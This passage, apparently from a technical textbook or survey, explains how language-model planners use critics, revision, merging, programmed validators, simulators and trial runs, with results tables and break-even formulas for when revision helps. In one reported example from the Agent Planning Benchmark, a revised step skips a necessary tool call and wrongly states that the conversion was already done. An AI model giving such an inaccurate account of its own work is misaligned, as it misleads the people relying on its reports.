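A simple use of a critic is reranking, which means choosing the best of several finished candidates. A system can also revise the best candidate repeatedly or search through partial solutions, but then it relies on the critic in every round. Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, measured how accurate a critic must be for the extra work to be worthwhile.

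In one experiment, CodeLlama-13B wrote database queries and short programs for maths problems, and a simulated critic with access to the right answer scored them. The critic gave the true score s with probability τ and the reversed score, 1 − s, otherwise. Reranking improved steadily as τ rose. Tree search did worse than the other methods when τ was 0.8 or lower and began to beat them at 0.9. Repeated revision was usually no better than reranking until τ reached 1. The paper concludes that tree search and revision both need a critic with at least 90% accuracy to beat reranking, but its results suggest that revision needs accuracy closer to 100%.

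The results with real critics were less encouraging. The table shows accuracy on Spider, a set of database questions. CodeLlama-13B got 62.3% right with a single query and no critic.

| Critic | Picks the correct query from a pair (%) | Reranking (%) | Repeated revision (%) | Tree search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, reading the query | 67.0 | 58.3 | 52.7 | 56.2 |
| GPT-3.5, also given the result of running it | 90.0 | 67.0 | 67.5 | 66.0 |
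| Simulated perfect critic | 100 | 71.0 | 76.0 | 76.2 |

The more elaborate methods had no clear advantage even with a critic that was 90% accurate on a fixed test. One reason is that the critic's errors add up over the rounds, as they did in the self-critique loop. With the strongest critic on Spider, reranking got 37 questions right that repeated revision got wrong. In 15 of them, revision had found a correct query and then replaced it with a wrong one that scored higher. Tree search was also at least 10 to 20 times slower than the other methods.

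These results describe models from 2023, and later studies test related questions rather than the 90% figure itself. Sun and colleagues reused the revision loop in *Talk Less, Verify More*, but did not vary the critic's accuracy. Results from Kwok and colleagues suggest that simple selection can help when the critic is right on about 78% of pairs. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that search guided by a trained critic beat independent sampling when there were few samples, but fell behind as the number grew, especially on harder problems.

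*Verifier Noise Is a Temperature* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to doubt that one threshold fits every system. It analyses a search that repeatedly changes a solution and keeps the new version if it scores higher. With one standard type of random error in the scores, the search ends up favouring solutions of quality f by a factor of exp(f/b), where b is the size of the error. This has the same form as LAC's reweighting, with 1/b in place of α, so a noisier critic has less influence on the outcome. Whether repeated improvement beats picking the best of many independent candidates also depends on how often very large errors and very good candidates occur. If both quality and error follow a bell curve and the critic rescores both versions each time, repeated improvement does better only for a limited range of budgets, and independent candidates do better above that range.

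## Deciding whether to revise, and revising

The system can act on the top-ranked plan unchanged or make another model call to revise it. Revision may repair a faulty plan or break a good one, so a designer has to decide when to revise as well as how.

### The refinement flag

In SGA-ACR, the critic decides when to revise by setting the refinement flag. It is prompted to base the flag on its own comments about the top-ranked plan. The flag adds only a few words to a reply the system needs anyway.

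If the flag is wrongly set to yes, revision may damage a good plan, and if it is wrongly set to no, a faulty plan goes to the agent. Fan and colleagues print a log that may show a false no. The top-ranked plan was to collect stone, make a stone pickaxe and make a stone sword. The critic wrote that both tools were infeasible because the player had not placed a table yet, but it set the flag to no, so the plan went to the game agent without a step for placing one. However, in its comments on the other two candidates, the critic wrote that the player could craft a wooden sword at the table, so either the flag or the complaint was wrong. A program could catch this kind of contradiction by setting the flag to yes whenever the comments mark a step of the top-ranked plan as infeasible.

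### Repair, merge or start again

The refiner can make a local repair, merge several candidates or write a new plan. For the weekend trip, moving plan C's museum visit from Monday to Sunday is a local repair. The refiner could also combine the flight and museum day from plan A with the hotel from plan B, for a total of €550 including meals and the museum. A new plan might use a train and a different hotel.

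A local repair keeps most of what the critic has already checked, but it also keeps the plan's basic idea, even if that idea is poor. A fresh plan can replace the idea, but the critic hasn't checked any of the new steps. Merging plans reuses steps the critic has approved, though a step that works in one plan may fail in another. For example, plan C's hotel works with plan C's flight, but with plan B's cheaper flight the traveller would arrive after the front desk had closed.

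In SGA-ACR, the refiner can draw on all the candidate plans. Its prompt instructs it to decide first whether the top-ranked plan needs changing, and to return that plan unchanged if not. The refiner can therefore overrule the critic's decision to revise, but it isn't called when the critic decides against revision.

*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes a stricter method of merging, applied to research proposals. The system picks one proposal as the host, which sets the central question. It adds a part from another proposal only if that part fixes a recorded weakness or improves the plan for testing the idea, and it records why it rejected the other parts. An evaluator then checks the merged proposal, and a repair loop deals with any faults. SGA-ACR does not restrict what the refiner may borrow or check the result.

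### Merging compared with selecting

Most of the recent tests of merging use questions with one right answer, such as maths problems, rather than plans. Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, merge repeatedly:

1. The model writes N separate solutions.
2. A program draws N random groups of K solutions from them.
3. For each group, the model reads the question and the K solutions and writes an improved one.
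4. The N new solutions replace the old ones, and steps 2 and 3 repeat.
5. At the end, the program picks a solution at random or takes the most common answer.

The model has to detect errors while it merges solutions, because no critic scores them. With K = 1, the method is ordinary self-revision, and the paper reports that K = 2 already does much better. With N = 16, K = 4 and ten rounds, Gemini 3 Flash went from 37.8% to 59.3% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. That takes at least 160 model calls per puzzle, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation. But in tests with a small model, Qwen3-4B, the method beat both choosing among independent attempts and repeatedly revising one attempt.

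Repeated merging makes the solutions more alike because it keeps reusing the same patterns of reasoning. A larger N preserves variety, but good ideas then take more rounds to spread.

In *Compute as Teacher* (2025), the merged answer differed from the majority vote on 5–7% of questions and was right in 82–86% of those cases. On about 1% of questions, it was right even though every attempt was wrong, which no selection method could achieve. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) argues for selection instead, citing evidence that merged answers often copy one of the inputs. It adds that selection is easier to train, because a program can mark the candidates right or wrong in advance, whereas merging produces a new answer that must be checked separately.

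When a merger produces a correct answer from wrong candidates, the model may have solved the problem again rather than combined their good parts. Farmanfarmaian (2026), in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, tested this by having Qwen3-4B answer 60 competition maths problems with or without first reading four candidate solutions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, along with the result of voting among the four candidates.

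| Correct candidates out of four | Merging (%) | Fresh attempt (%) | Voting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 27.7 | 0.0 |
| One | 67.2 | 43.0 | 15.6 |
| Two or more | 88.7 | 59.7 | 96.0 |

When all the candidates were wrong, reading them made the model less accurate. Its wrong answers matched one of the candidates' answers 85% of the time on one competition and 89% on the other, compared with 37% and 51% for fresh attempts. But reading solutions to unrelated problems also lowered accuracy, by 16 points, so copying is probably not the whole explanation. The model wrote about 1,700 tokens on average after reading the wrong candidates, compared with 8,300 when it started afresh, so it may have reasoned less when it had something to read.

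When two or more candidates were correct, merging clearly beat a fresh attempt but had no proven advantage over voting. When exactly one was correct, merging scored far above voting, but its lead over a fresh attempt was not significant by the paper's test. When none were correct, merging did significantly worse than a fresh attempt, though the two methods' results differed on only about 20 problems.

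Voting is of little use for plans because two valid plans rarely match word for word. Merging is therefore most promising when one candidate is good and the critic has failed to identify it. If the critic rejects every candidate, a fresh plan may be better. In the selection example from the previous section, there is a 76% chance that three rejected plans are all invalid (0.913³). However, the model in Farmanfarmaian's test received no critiques. A refiner that learns from the critic that the museum closes on Mondays has information that a fresh attempt would lack. A designer could give a new attempt these facts without the failed plans, but the experiment did not test this option.

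### Over-refinement in two SGA-ACR logs

Over-refinement means revising a plan that was already good and making it worse. Fan and colleagues ran a version of SGA-ACR without the flag, so the refiner worked on every plan. This version scored about a point lower than the full system, and they print two logs from it.

In the first case, the player has a wooden pickaxe and can see a tree and a table. The top-ranked plan was to collect wood, make a wooden sword and collect stone, and the critic judged every step feasible. The refiner dropped the sword and added a furnace from the second-ranked plan, saying this combined the strengths of both. The critic had warned that the player might not have enough stone for the furnace. Fan and colleagues count the new plan as worse, but the log is weak evidence that refinement made the plan worse, because the new plan is riskier but not clearly invalid, and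 placing a furnace is also an achievement.

The second log is much clearer. The player has some wood, a wooden pickaxe and a wooden sword, and can see stone. The critic judged the two leading candidates as follows.

| | Plan A, ranked first | Plan B, ranked second |
|---|---|---|
| First subgoal | Place table: feasible | Collect stone: feasible |
| Second subgoal | Collect stone: feasible | Place furnace: possibly infeasible (may lack stone) |
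| Third subgoal | Make stone pickaxe: feasible | Make stone pickaxe: infeasible (no table) |

The refiner wrote that plan A met all the prerequisites in the fewest steps and that plan B offered longer-term progress through an early furnace. It then output plan B verbatim. This revision removed the table from the plan, though the player needed one to make the pickaxe. The game agent might still have placed a table unprompted, but the plan itself no longer worked.

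The refiner's prompt allows it to leave a good plan alone, but it revised the plan in both cases. Fan and colleagues conclude that the critic should decide whether to revise, since the flag prompts it to reconsider its own comments. The logs were chosen to illustrate the problem, so they do not show how often it occurs.

### Repair rate, break rate and the break-even point

The repair rate, r, is the share of invalid plans that revision makes valid. The break rate, b, is the share of valid plans that revision makes invalid. Suppose a share A₀ of plans is valid before revision and the refiner revises all of them. The valid plans afterwards are those that survived revision plus those it repaired:

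A₁ = A₀(1 − b) + (1 − A₀)r

Revision helps if it repairs more plans than it breaks, that is, if (1 − A₀)r > A₀b. The two sides are equal at the break-even point:

A₀ = r/(r + b)

If a refiner repairs half of invalid plans (r = 0.5) and breaks 30% of valid ones (b = 0.3), the break-even point is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. Revision therefore lowers the number of valid plans if the planner already gets more than 62.5% of them right. If 40 of 100 plans are valid, revision repairs 30 and breaks 12, leaving 58 valid. If 80 are valid, it repairs 10 and breaks 24, leaving 66.

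In the selection example, three candidates and a critic with a 30% false-acceptance rate produced a valid choice 61% of the time. The next table adds a refiner with the same r and b and compares several rules for when to use it.

| When the refiner revises the chosen plan | Calculation | Final plan is valid |
|---|---|---|
| Never | – | 0.61 |
| Always | 0.61 × 0.7 + 0.39 × 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Only if the critic rejected all three candidates | 0.903 × 0.667 + 0.097 × (0.087 × 0.7 + 0.913 × 0.5) | 0.65 |
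| Only if a fresh, independent check rejects it | 0.61 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7) + 0.39 × 0.7 × 0.5 | 0.73 |
| Only if it is really invalid | 0.61 + 0.39 × 0.5 | 0.81 |

Always revising gains almost nothing because the share of chosen plans that are valid, 0.61, is so close to the break-even point. Revising only the plans the critic rejected does a little better, but the critic has already accepted most of the invalid plans that survive selection. In 1,000 tasks, the chosen plan is invalid about 390 times. The critic accepted 301 of those plans, so only the other 89 go to the refiner.

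A fresh check with the same error rates would catch 273 (70%) of the 390 invalid plans, and the refiner would repair about half of those 273. The check would also wrongly reject 61 valid plans, and the refiner would break about 18 of them.

A flag that catches a share h of invalid plans and wrongly catches a share g of valid ones changes the break-even point to

A₀ = hr/(hr + gb)

For the fresh check, h = 0.7 and g = 0.1, so the break-even point rises from 0.625 to 0.35/0.38 ≈ 0.92. Even a strong planner could then benefit from revision. This assumes that r and b stay the same for flagged plans. In practice, when the check rejects a valid plan, it reports a nonexistent error, and a refiner that tries to fix that error is more likely to break the plan.

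The check also has to be independent, which is hard when it uses the same model and the same facts. SGA-ACR's flag comes from the same reply as the ranking, so it is closer to the rule that scored 0.65 than to the one that scored 0.73. Using a different model, or a prompt with newly retrieved facts, would make the check more independent.

### Revision experiments in the Agent Planning Benchmark

For the Agent Planning Benchmark, Sun and colleagues had six open models revise both whole plans and single next steps. Each model wrote a first draft. Then either the same model or a stronger critic, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote a critique of it, and the original model wrote a final version. Some review prompts listed the benchmark's six error types, such as broken constraints and misused tools, while others contained only a general instruction to check the draft. The printed review prompts contain no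 reference answer.

The table averages the results for the six models. The percentages suggest that each model had 150 tasks of each kind.

| | Whole plans correct (%) | Next steps correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 22.9 | 71.2 |
| Self-review, general | 26.3 | 63.3 |
| Self-review, error types named | 44.6 | 66.2 |
| Claude's review, general | 37.7 | 74.9 |
| Claude's review, error types named | 53.7 | 75.9 |

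Whole plans improved in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and method. InternVL3.5-241B gained the most, going from 22% to 60% with Claude's review and the error types. For next steps, self-review lowered the score in 10 of 12 combinations. Qwen3VL-235B, for example, fell from 78% to 67% with self-review and no error types. Claude's review raised the next-step score in 11 of 12 combinations and left the other unchanged.

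Naming the error types improved whole plans a great deal, even when a model reviewed its own work. Some of that gain may come from revealing how the benchmark scores plans, because the judge checked for the same six types. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the stronger critic, scored 64.1% by itself on the benchmark's full set of whole-plan tasks, more than any of the six models scored with its help. A designer who can use the stronger model may therefore get better results by having it write the plan.

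In one printed example, a review made a correct step worse. The task was to compare early predictions about AI and calculate an average timescale. The first draft correctly called a tool to convert phrases such as "5–15 years" into numbers. The review proposed skipping the conversion to save time and using the midpoint, 10, for that phrase. The revised step went straight to the calculation, used 7.5 instead of 10, and wrongly stated that the conversion was already done. The review prompt had included warnings against both skipping necessary steps and over-correcting.

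The break-even formula fits the broad pattern. Accuracy on whole plans started between 9% and 31%, well below the example's break-even point of 62.5%, and nearly always improved. Accuracy on next steps started between 60% and 79%, mostly above that point, and usually fell under self-review.

The result of revising depends on the quality of the review as well as the starting score, because the review's quality changes r and b, and with them the break-even point. Claude's review improved the same next steps that self-review damaged. For Qwen3VL-235B to rise from 78% with Claude's help, its repair rate must have been more than 3.5 times its break rate. The one whole-plan failure, a fall from 31% to 27% for Qwen3VL-32B under general self-review, implies a break rate more than twice the repair rate. With Claude's review and the error types, the same model rose to 57%.

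The published results give only the net change, so they limit the possible values of r and b but do not determine either. InternVL3.5-241B's rise from 22% to 60% requires a repair rate of at least 49%, even if revision broke nothing. Qwen3VL-235B's fall from 78% to 67% implies a break rate between 14%, if revision repaired nothing, and 42%, if it repaired every faulty step.

### Does a better plan lead to better results?

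Sun and colleagues also had agents carry out the plans on 200 tasks each from ToolSandbox and τ²-bench, two tests of agents that use tools while talking to a user. Each agent acted with no plan, a first draft, or a draft it had revised once. ToolSandbox measures how closely the agent's actions match the expected course of the task, and τ²-bench gives a reward for completing it.

| Test and model | Plans judged correct, before → after revision (%) | No plan | First draft | Revised plan |
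|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox, GPT-4o | 61.5 → 84.5 | 76.3 | 79.2 | 83.3 |
| ToolSandbox, Qwen3-VL-235B | 75.5 → 88.0 | 80.7 | 79.1 | 84.6 |
| ToolSandbox, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.5 → 92.0 | 85.5 | 86.0 | 89.4 |
| τ²-bench, GPT-4o | 35.0 → 65.5 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| τ²-bench, Qwen3-VL-235B | 32.5 → 62.5 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| τ²-bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.0 → 83.5 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

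Revision improved the results in all six cases, by 3.4 to 5.5 points on ToolSandbox and 0.03 to 0.07 on τ²-bench. The agents and settings were otherwise the same, so the revised plans are the likely cause. The gains in execution look small compared with the gains in judged correctness, although the scales differ. An agent can often recover from a faulty plan once it sees the results of its actions, and it can still fail with a good plan.

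The critic had far more help in these tests than in the earlier ones. Gemini 3 Pro reviewed the drafts with access to hidden reference information. For ToolSandbox, this included the milestones the agent had to reach, and for τ²-bench, a valid sequence of actions and the success criteria. Its instructions barred it from revealing reference actions, tool inputs or solution steps, so the planner received only a grade, the error types and an explanation of the faults. Even so, a critic with the answer can identify the right fault and leave the sound parts alone. That may be why even Gemini 2.5 Flash's plans for ToolSandbox, which started at 81.5%, improved. A single round of revision would probably achieve less if the critic didn't have the answer.

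### Repeated rounds and when to stop

If one revision helps, a second might help more. With constant r and b and no flag, the share of valid plans after n rounds is

Aₙ = A* + (1 − r − b)ⁿ(A₀ − A*), where A* = r/(r + b)

The long-run level A* equals the break-even point. With r = 0.5 and b = 0.3, a planner that starts at 20% rises to 54%, 61% and 62% over three rounds, and one that starts at 90% falls to 68%, 64% and 63%. In both cases, most of the change happens in the first round, and later rounds repair and break almost equal numbers of plans.

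*Judge, Then Drive* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested repeated revision on 44 difficult routes in simulated driving. Its system, CriticVLA, proposes a path for the car, describes the path's risks in words and adjusts the path.

| Rounds of revision | Routes completed successfully (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 61.4 |
| 1 | 72.7 |
| 2 | 75.0 |
| 3 | 70.5 |

The first round added five successful routes and the second added one. The third lost two, which could be chance. On the full set of 220 routes, one round raised the success rate only from the first draft's 70.6% to 73.3%. Yang and colleagues recommend a single round.

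They also give a theoretical reason for diminishing returns. They assume that, on paths like those in its training data, the critic closes at least a fixed fraction of the gap between the current path and the best possible one, which they estimate at about 10%. But each revision creates a new path, which may be unlike anything in the training data. To guarantee continued improvement as the gap shrinks, their proof requires training examples ever closer to the revised paths, and no realistic dataset would contain such examples. They also included good paths in the training data so that the critic would learn when to change almost nothing, which serves much the same purpose as a refinement flag.

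A system that allows several rounds of revision needs a stopping rule. The database-query loop in *Talk Less, Verify More* runs for at most ten rounds. It stops early if the best candidate's score exceeds 0.99, since the query already looks right, or if the score fails to improve for three rounds in a row, since the search has stalled.

How well the same rule works can depend on the score. Sun and colleagues compared an ordinary critic's score with one based on back-translation, in which GPT-3.5 turns the query back into a question and judges whether it matches the original. On 400 database questions, back-translation cut the running time from 29 to 13.5 hours and raised accuracy from 44.3% to 46.0%. On maths problems, where the candidates were short programs, it lowered accuracy from 29% to 22%. They suggest that back-translation can confirm what a program is about but cannot verify each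 step of its reasoning. If so, a high score could end the loop with a wrong answer.

A loop should also store each plan with its score, since the last plan is not always the best. It can then return the highest-scoring plan, though this won't help when the critic gives a broken plan the highest score. The designer must also decide what happens if the rounds run out while the critic still finds a fault. In a game, the agent can try the plan anyway, but if the next step is buying a non-refundable ticket, it would be safer to report the remaining fault and ask the traveller what to do.

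## Checks by programs, simulators and trial runs

A critic that only reads a plan has to rely on its own knowledge and the facts in its prompt. A designer can give it better evidence from any of three sources. A validator tests each step against written rules, a simulator predicts what each step would do, and a trial run carries out the step and records the result. The table shows what each could contribute to the weekend trip.

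| Source | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Validator | The plan costs €550 and the museum visit falls within the listed hours | That the listed hours are right, or that no rule is missing |
| Simulator | What would probably happen if the flight landed late | What will actually happen |
| Trial run | The hotel offers the room at €130 today | That the room will still be free tomorrow |

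### LLM-Modulo: the model proposes and programs decide

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, argue that language models cannot reliably plan or check plans, but are good at suggesting them. Their LLM-Modulo design therefore lets a model propose plans and gives programs the power to accept them:

1. The model receives the problem and writes a plan.
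2. The system converts the plan into the format that each checking program needs. A language model can do this conversion.
3. The programs test the hard constraints, such as preconditions, timing and budget.
4. If every program passes the plan, the system returns it.
5. If not, a controller combines the objections into a new prompt, and the model tries again until it reaches a limit.

The objections can range from "try again" to a list of every fault or a suggested alternative. Language models may comment on style, but they cannot approve a plan that fails a hard constraint. People help write the rules once per domain and clarify the request once per problem, but don't take part in the loop.

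VAL, the validator that Bohnet and colleagues used for their oracle, can check plans for problems written in PDDL, the formal notation described earlier. According to *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026), most planning systems that combine VAL with a language model use it to filter plans, guide repairs or clean datasets.

A checker is sound if it never passes a plan that breaks its rules. With sound checkers, every plan the system returns obeys the rules, however unreliable the model is. Soundness doesn't guarantee that the system will return a plan, because the model still has to propose a valid one. In tests from 2023, whose best model was GPT-4, feedback from VAL raised the success rate to 82% on Blocksworld and 70% on Logistics. The success rate reached only about 10% on Mystery Blocksworld, where the model seldom proposed anything plausible. In the other 90% of cases, the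 system could at least report that it had no valid plan.

### What happens when a rule is missing

The guarantee covers only the rules that someone has written down. If the programs check the budget and dates but not the museum's opening hours, a plan to visit on a Monday, when the museum is closed, will pass every time. Generating more plans doesn't solve this. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, point out that repeated attempts leave the false acceptance rate unchanged, which limits accuracy however much computation the system uses.

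Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for this limit. Suppose each plan for a task has a probability p of being valid, and the checker passes a share τ of valid plans and f of invalid ones. If the system writes N independent plans and picks at random among those that pass, then

P(success) = (τp/s) · [1 − (1 − s)ᴺ], where s = τp + f(1 − p)

Here s is the probability that a plan passes. The term in square brackets is the probability that at least one plan passes, and τp/s is the share of passing plans that are valid. Only the bracketed term increases with more plans, so extra candidates soon stopped helping in the earlier selection example.

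A program that lacks a rule might pass every valid plan (τ = 1) but also 20% of invalid ones. With p = 0.4, the success rate then levels off at 77%. On a harder task, with p = 0.1, it cannot exceed 36%.

Better planners can make an incomplete checker less reliable. Iyengar used the original tests for HumanEval, a set of coding problems, to check programs written by 17 models, and a larger set of tests to determine which programs were correct. Stronger models wrote fewer wrong programs, but the original tests accepted a larger share of them, 31% for GPT-4o compared with 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model. The same probably applies to plans, because a planner that obeys every rule the checker tests can fail only on rules the checker omits.

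A checker can also be too strict. In *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) found that a calendar benchmark accepted only one stored solution per problem, although some problems had several valid meeting times. They rewrote the check to accept any valid time.

### Later results with programmed checks

Gundawar and colleagues tested LLM-Modulo on TravelPlanner and three other scheduling tasks. One program first checked that the plan was in a readable format, and others then checked the constraints. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved with a single call and after up to ten rounds of the loop.

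| Task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | 2.8 → 15.0 | 8.3 → 23.9 | 4.4 → 25.0 |
| Trips through several cities | 6.2 → 12.1 | 3.4 → 40.0 | 39.4 → 47.0 |
| Meetings with friends | 32.8 → 51.9 | 49.1 → 59.8 | 57.1 → 69.5 |
| Calendar scheduling | 36.9 → 61.6 | 56.1 → 83.3 | 72.9 → 88.8 |

The checks came from the benchmarks' own scoring code, so they matched the definition of success unusually well. Even so, a missing rule may have affected the meetings task. The goal of that task is to see as many friends as possible, but the paper describes only a check for conflicts in time and place. That check would pass a plan to meet one friend and skip the rest.

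The system can also use a failed check to change the model's later prompts. In one variant, when a flat required a seven-night stay and the trip lasted five, the system removed the flat from later prompts. This raised GPT-4o's score on TravelPlanner from 21.1% to 36.1%, but barely helped GPT-4o-mini. In another variant, GPT-4o-mini wrote several schedules in each round and the system followed up on all of them. Its calendar score after ten rounds rose from 61.6% to 87.4%, but this required many more candidates.

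A conventional planner can also do the planning in place of the language model. In one experiment in *SokoBench* (2026), the model wrote a formal description of a Sokoban puzzle, in which the player pushes boxes to target squares. A program checked that the description was well formed, and the planner solved it using rules that people had written and verified. This was considerably slower than having the model reason alone. It also shifts the risk of error to the description, because the planner's solution is useless if the model has described the puzzle wrongly.

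### Mind Evolution: revising a population of plans

Ten rounds left most TravelPlanner tasks unsolved. Lee, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking*, solved nearly all of them by letting a programmed evaluator guide a much larger search. Their method, Mind Evolution, comes from Google DeepMind and adapts genetic algorithms, which improve a population of solutions by combining and changing the better ones:

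1. The model writes several plans independently.
2. The evaluator scores each plan and describes the constraints it breaks.
3. The system draws up to five plans at random, favouring those with high scores.
4. The model, acting as critic, analyses these plans and the evaluator's feedback and suggests corrections. Acting as author, it then writes one new plan.
5. The critic and author revise that plan over several turns, and all the versions join the population.
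6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until a plan passes or ten generations are complete.

The author role does the refiner's job, and the critic role interprets the evaluator's results instead of judging the plan itself. The system keeps four separate populations of plans to preserve variety. In each generation, it copies the five best plans from each population to the next population. It generates up to 800 plans per task.

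Lee and colleagues compared this with writing up to 800 independent plans and with revising ten drafts for up to 80 turns each. All the searches used Gemini 1.5 Flash and the same evaluator. The table gives the success rate, then the average number of model calls and cost per task at October 2024 prices.

| Method | TravelPlanner | Trips through several cities | Meetings with friends |
|---|---|---|---|
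| One call | 5.6% (1; $0.001) | 20.6% (1; under $0.001) | 20.8% (1; $0.001) |
| Independent plans | 55.6% (472; $0.47) | 77.2% (274; $0.10) | 69.4% (444; $0.39) |
| Ten drafts, revised repeatedly | 82.8% (280; $2.75) | 74.4% (391; $3.23) | 62.0% (484; $2.53) |
| Mind Evolution | 95.6% (174; $0.29) | 96.2% (168; $0.17) | 85.0% (406; $0.52) |

Running the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro on the tasks that Flash had failed raised the totals to 100%, 100% and 98.4%. On TravelPlanner, Mind Evolution with Flash cost about 290 times as much as a single Flash call. That was still less than the $0.60 for one call to o1-preview, OpenAI's reasoning model at the time, which solved 11.7% of the tasks.

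The evaluator's feedback also gave the model commonsense rules that TravelPlanner applies but leaves out of the request, such as not eating at the same restaurant twice. The model wrote the independent plans without that feedback, which probably explains part of their low score. For a new kind of request, someone would have to write such rules into the evaluator first.

An evaluator may also be unable to determine when the search should stop. For the meetings task, the evaluator could detect conflicts and count the friends in a schedule, but it could not check whether a better schedule existed, so the search always ran to its limit.

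Lee and colleagues also added parts of the system one at a time on TravelPlanner. The basic search, guided by scores alone, solved 46.1% of tasks. Adding the critic raised this to 71.1%, and giving the critic more specific instructions raised it to 76.1%. Including the evaluator's written feedback raised it to 91.1%, and having the model pick varied plans to restart weak populations brought it to 95.6%. The size of each gain may depend on the order in which the parts were added, but the critic helped even though a program decided which plans were valid.

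### SPIRAL: a simulator inside a tree search

Mind Evolution needs a program that can evaluate a finished plan. For many tool-using tasks, the value of a step depends on what the tool would return, and running the tool may be slow, expensive or irreversible. SPIRAL, which Zhang, Ganapavarapu and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, predicts the tool's output instead of running it. One language model serves as planner, simulator and critic, with a different prompt for each role.

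The roles work inside a Monte Carlo tree search, in which each branch is a partial plan. The system repeats these steps up to 50 times:

1. It follows the most promising branch to its end.
2. The planner proposes the next tool call.
3. The simulator writes a plausible result for that call, and the critic scores the call's strategic value.
4. The system averages the critic's score with a basic validity score and adds the result to the record of every step on the branch.

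To choose a branch in step 1, the search calculates

UCT = v/c + C√(ln cₚ / c)

where v is the branch's total reward, c is the number of visits to it, cₚ is the number of visits to its parent, and C is 1.5. The first term favours branches that have done well and the second favours those the search has rarely tried. Suppose one branch has an average reward of 0.8 after seven visits and another has 0.6 after three. With ten visits to their parent, they score 1.66 and 1.91, so the search tries the second branch next.

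On a set of everyday tool-use tasks, Llama 4 Maverick solved 83.3% with SPIRAL and at most 60.6% with step-by-step reasoning and voting. Qwen 2.5 72B, which already solved 89.7% without SPIRAL, solved 97.7% with it. SPIRAL made more calls and took longer, but it used fewer tokens than voting among three or five chains of reasoning.

The simulator mattered most on tasks that used AI models from Hugging Face as tools. Without it, Llama 3.3 70B fell from 97.4% to 69.5% and Llama 4 Maverick from 93.0% to 55.3%. On the everyday tasks, the drops were only 5.5 and 2.3 points. The 28-point drop for Llama 3.3 on the Hugging Face tasks probably overstates the simulator's value, though. An ordinary tree search without SPIRAL's roles scored about 89% on those tasks with the same model, so removing the simulator seems to have disrupted the rest of the system.

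### When the simulator is a language model

SPIRAL's simulator generates plausible results that may be false. For example, an invented weather forecast can help the planner prepare for rain, but it isn't evidence that rain will fall.

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured how well seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, could simulate tools. Each of 400 tests gave the model a system's full state, a tool call and the tool's code. The model had to predict the tool's message and every change to the state. All the models got the new state right at least 97% of the time when the call changed nothing, but accuracy fell sharply when it changed something, as these results for DeepSeek-V3.2 show.

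| Number of changes | Message correct (%) | New state correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 80 | 22 |
| 3–6 | 76.5 | 8.5 |
| 7–12 | 26 | 4 |

With three to six changes, at least 68% of the predictions combined a correct message with a wrong state. In the travel example, the simulator might correctly report "booking confirmed" but fail to deduct the price, and a critic that reads only the message would then approve a later step the traveller can't afford. The test was strict, since one wrong detail made the whole state count as wrong, and some details, such as clock times, may have been impossible to predict. The models also answered without extended reasoning.

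One wrongly predicted state can cause errors in every later step. *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) gives the example of an agent that wrongly predicts a door has opened and keeps planning as if it could enter the next room. A search can make this worse by favouring branches that look good because of the simulator's mistakes. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes this as a known problem in reinforcement learning, where planners give high value to paths that would never work in reality.

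Training a language model on records of real outcomes can improve its predictions. *From Word to World* (2025) reports that models trained this way can keep track of a text environment over many steps, provided the training data cover the situations that arise. Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model that predicted states more accurately than all seven of the larger models.

Song and Cai instead compare the language model's prediction with that of a small, separately trained model, and ask for a revision when the two disagree. Their system succeeded on 83.8% of tasks, compared with 66.8% for an agent that only replanned. But the experiments used a program that imitated GPT-4o-mini, so the result needs confirmation with real models.

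Even an accurate simulator may not improve an agent's decisions. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let agents try actions in exact copies of their environments, which included games and robot tasks. Most of the nine models did slightly worse on average with this option, though the GPT-5 family did not. Some models almost never used the copies, and others misread the results. A pipeline can require simulation, but the critic still has to interpret the result correctly.

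### Running the plan and translating it back

A trial run produces a real result instead of a prediction. *Talk Less, Verify More*, whose correction loop and back-translation check appeared earlier, also tested a version that runs each candidate program and returns the result or error message to the model that wrote the program. CodeLlama-7B wrote the programs and GPT-3.5 was the critic. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

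| Task | Ordinary critic | Back-translation | Execution results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider (database questions) | 44.3 | 46.0 | 46.5 |
| Bird (harder database questions) | 10.3 | 12.3 | 15.0 |
| GSM8K (maths problems) | 29.0 | 22.0 | 41.0 |

All three versions discarded programs that would not run, so the gain in the last column probably comes from showing the model what happened when its programs ran. The differences on Spider are small, but the 12-point gain on 500 maths problems is substantial. On Spider, the execution version took 18.5 hours, faster than the ordinary critic but slower than back-translation.

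Execution and back-translation catch different mistakes. If a user asks for the cheapest hotels but the query sorts prices from high to low, the query will still run without an error. Translating it back into words gives "Which hotels are the most expensive?", which reveals the mistake. Execution results helped more on maths, where back-translation can miss errors in individual steps.

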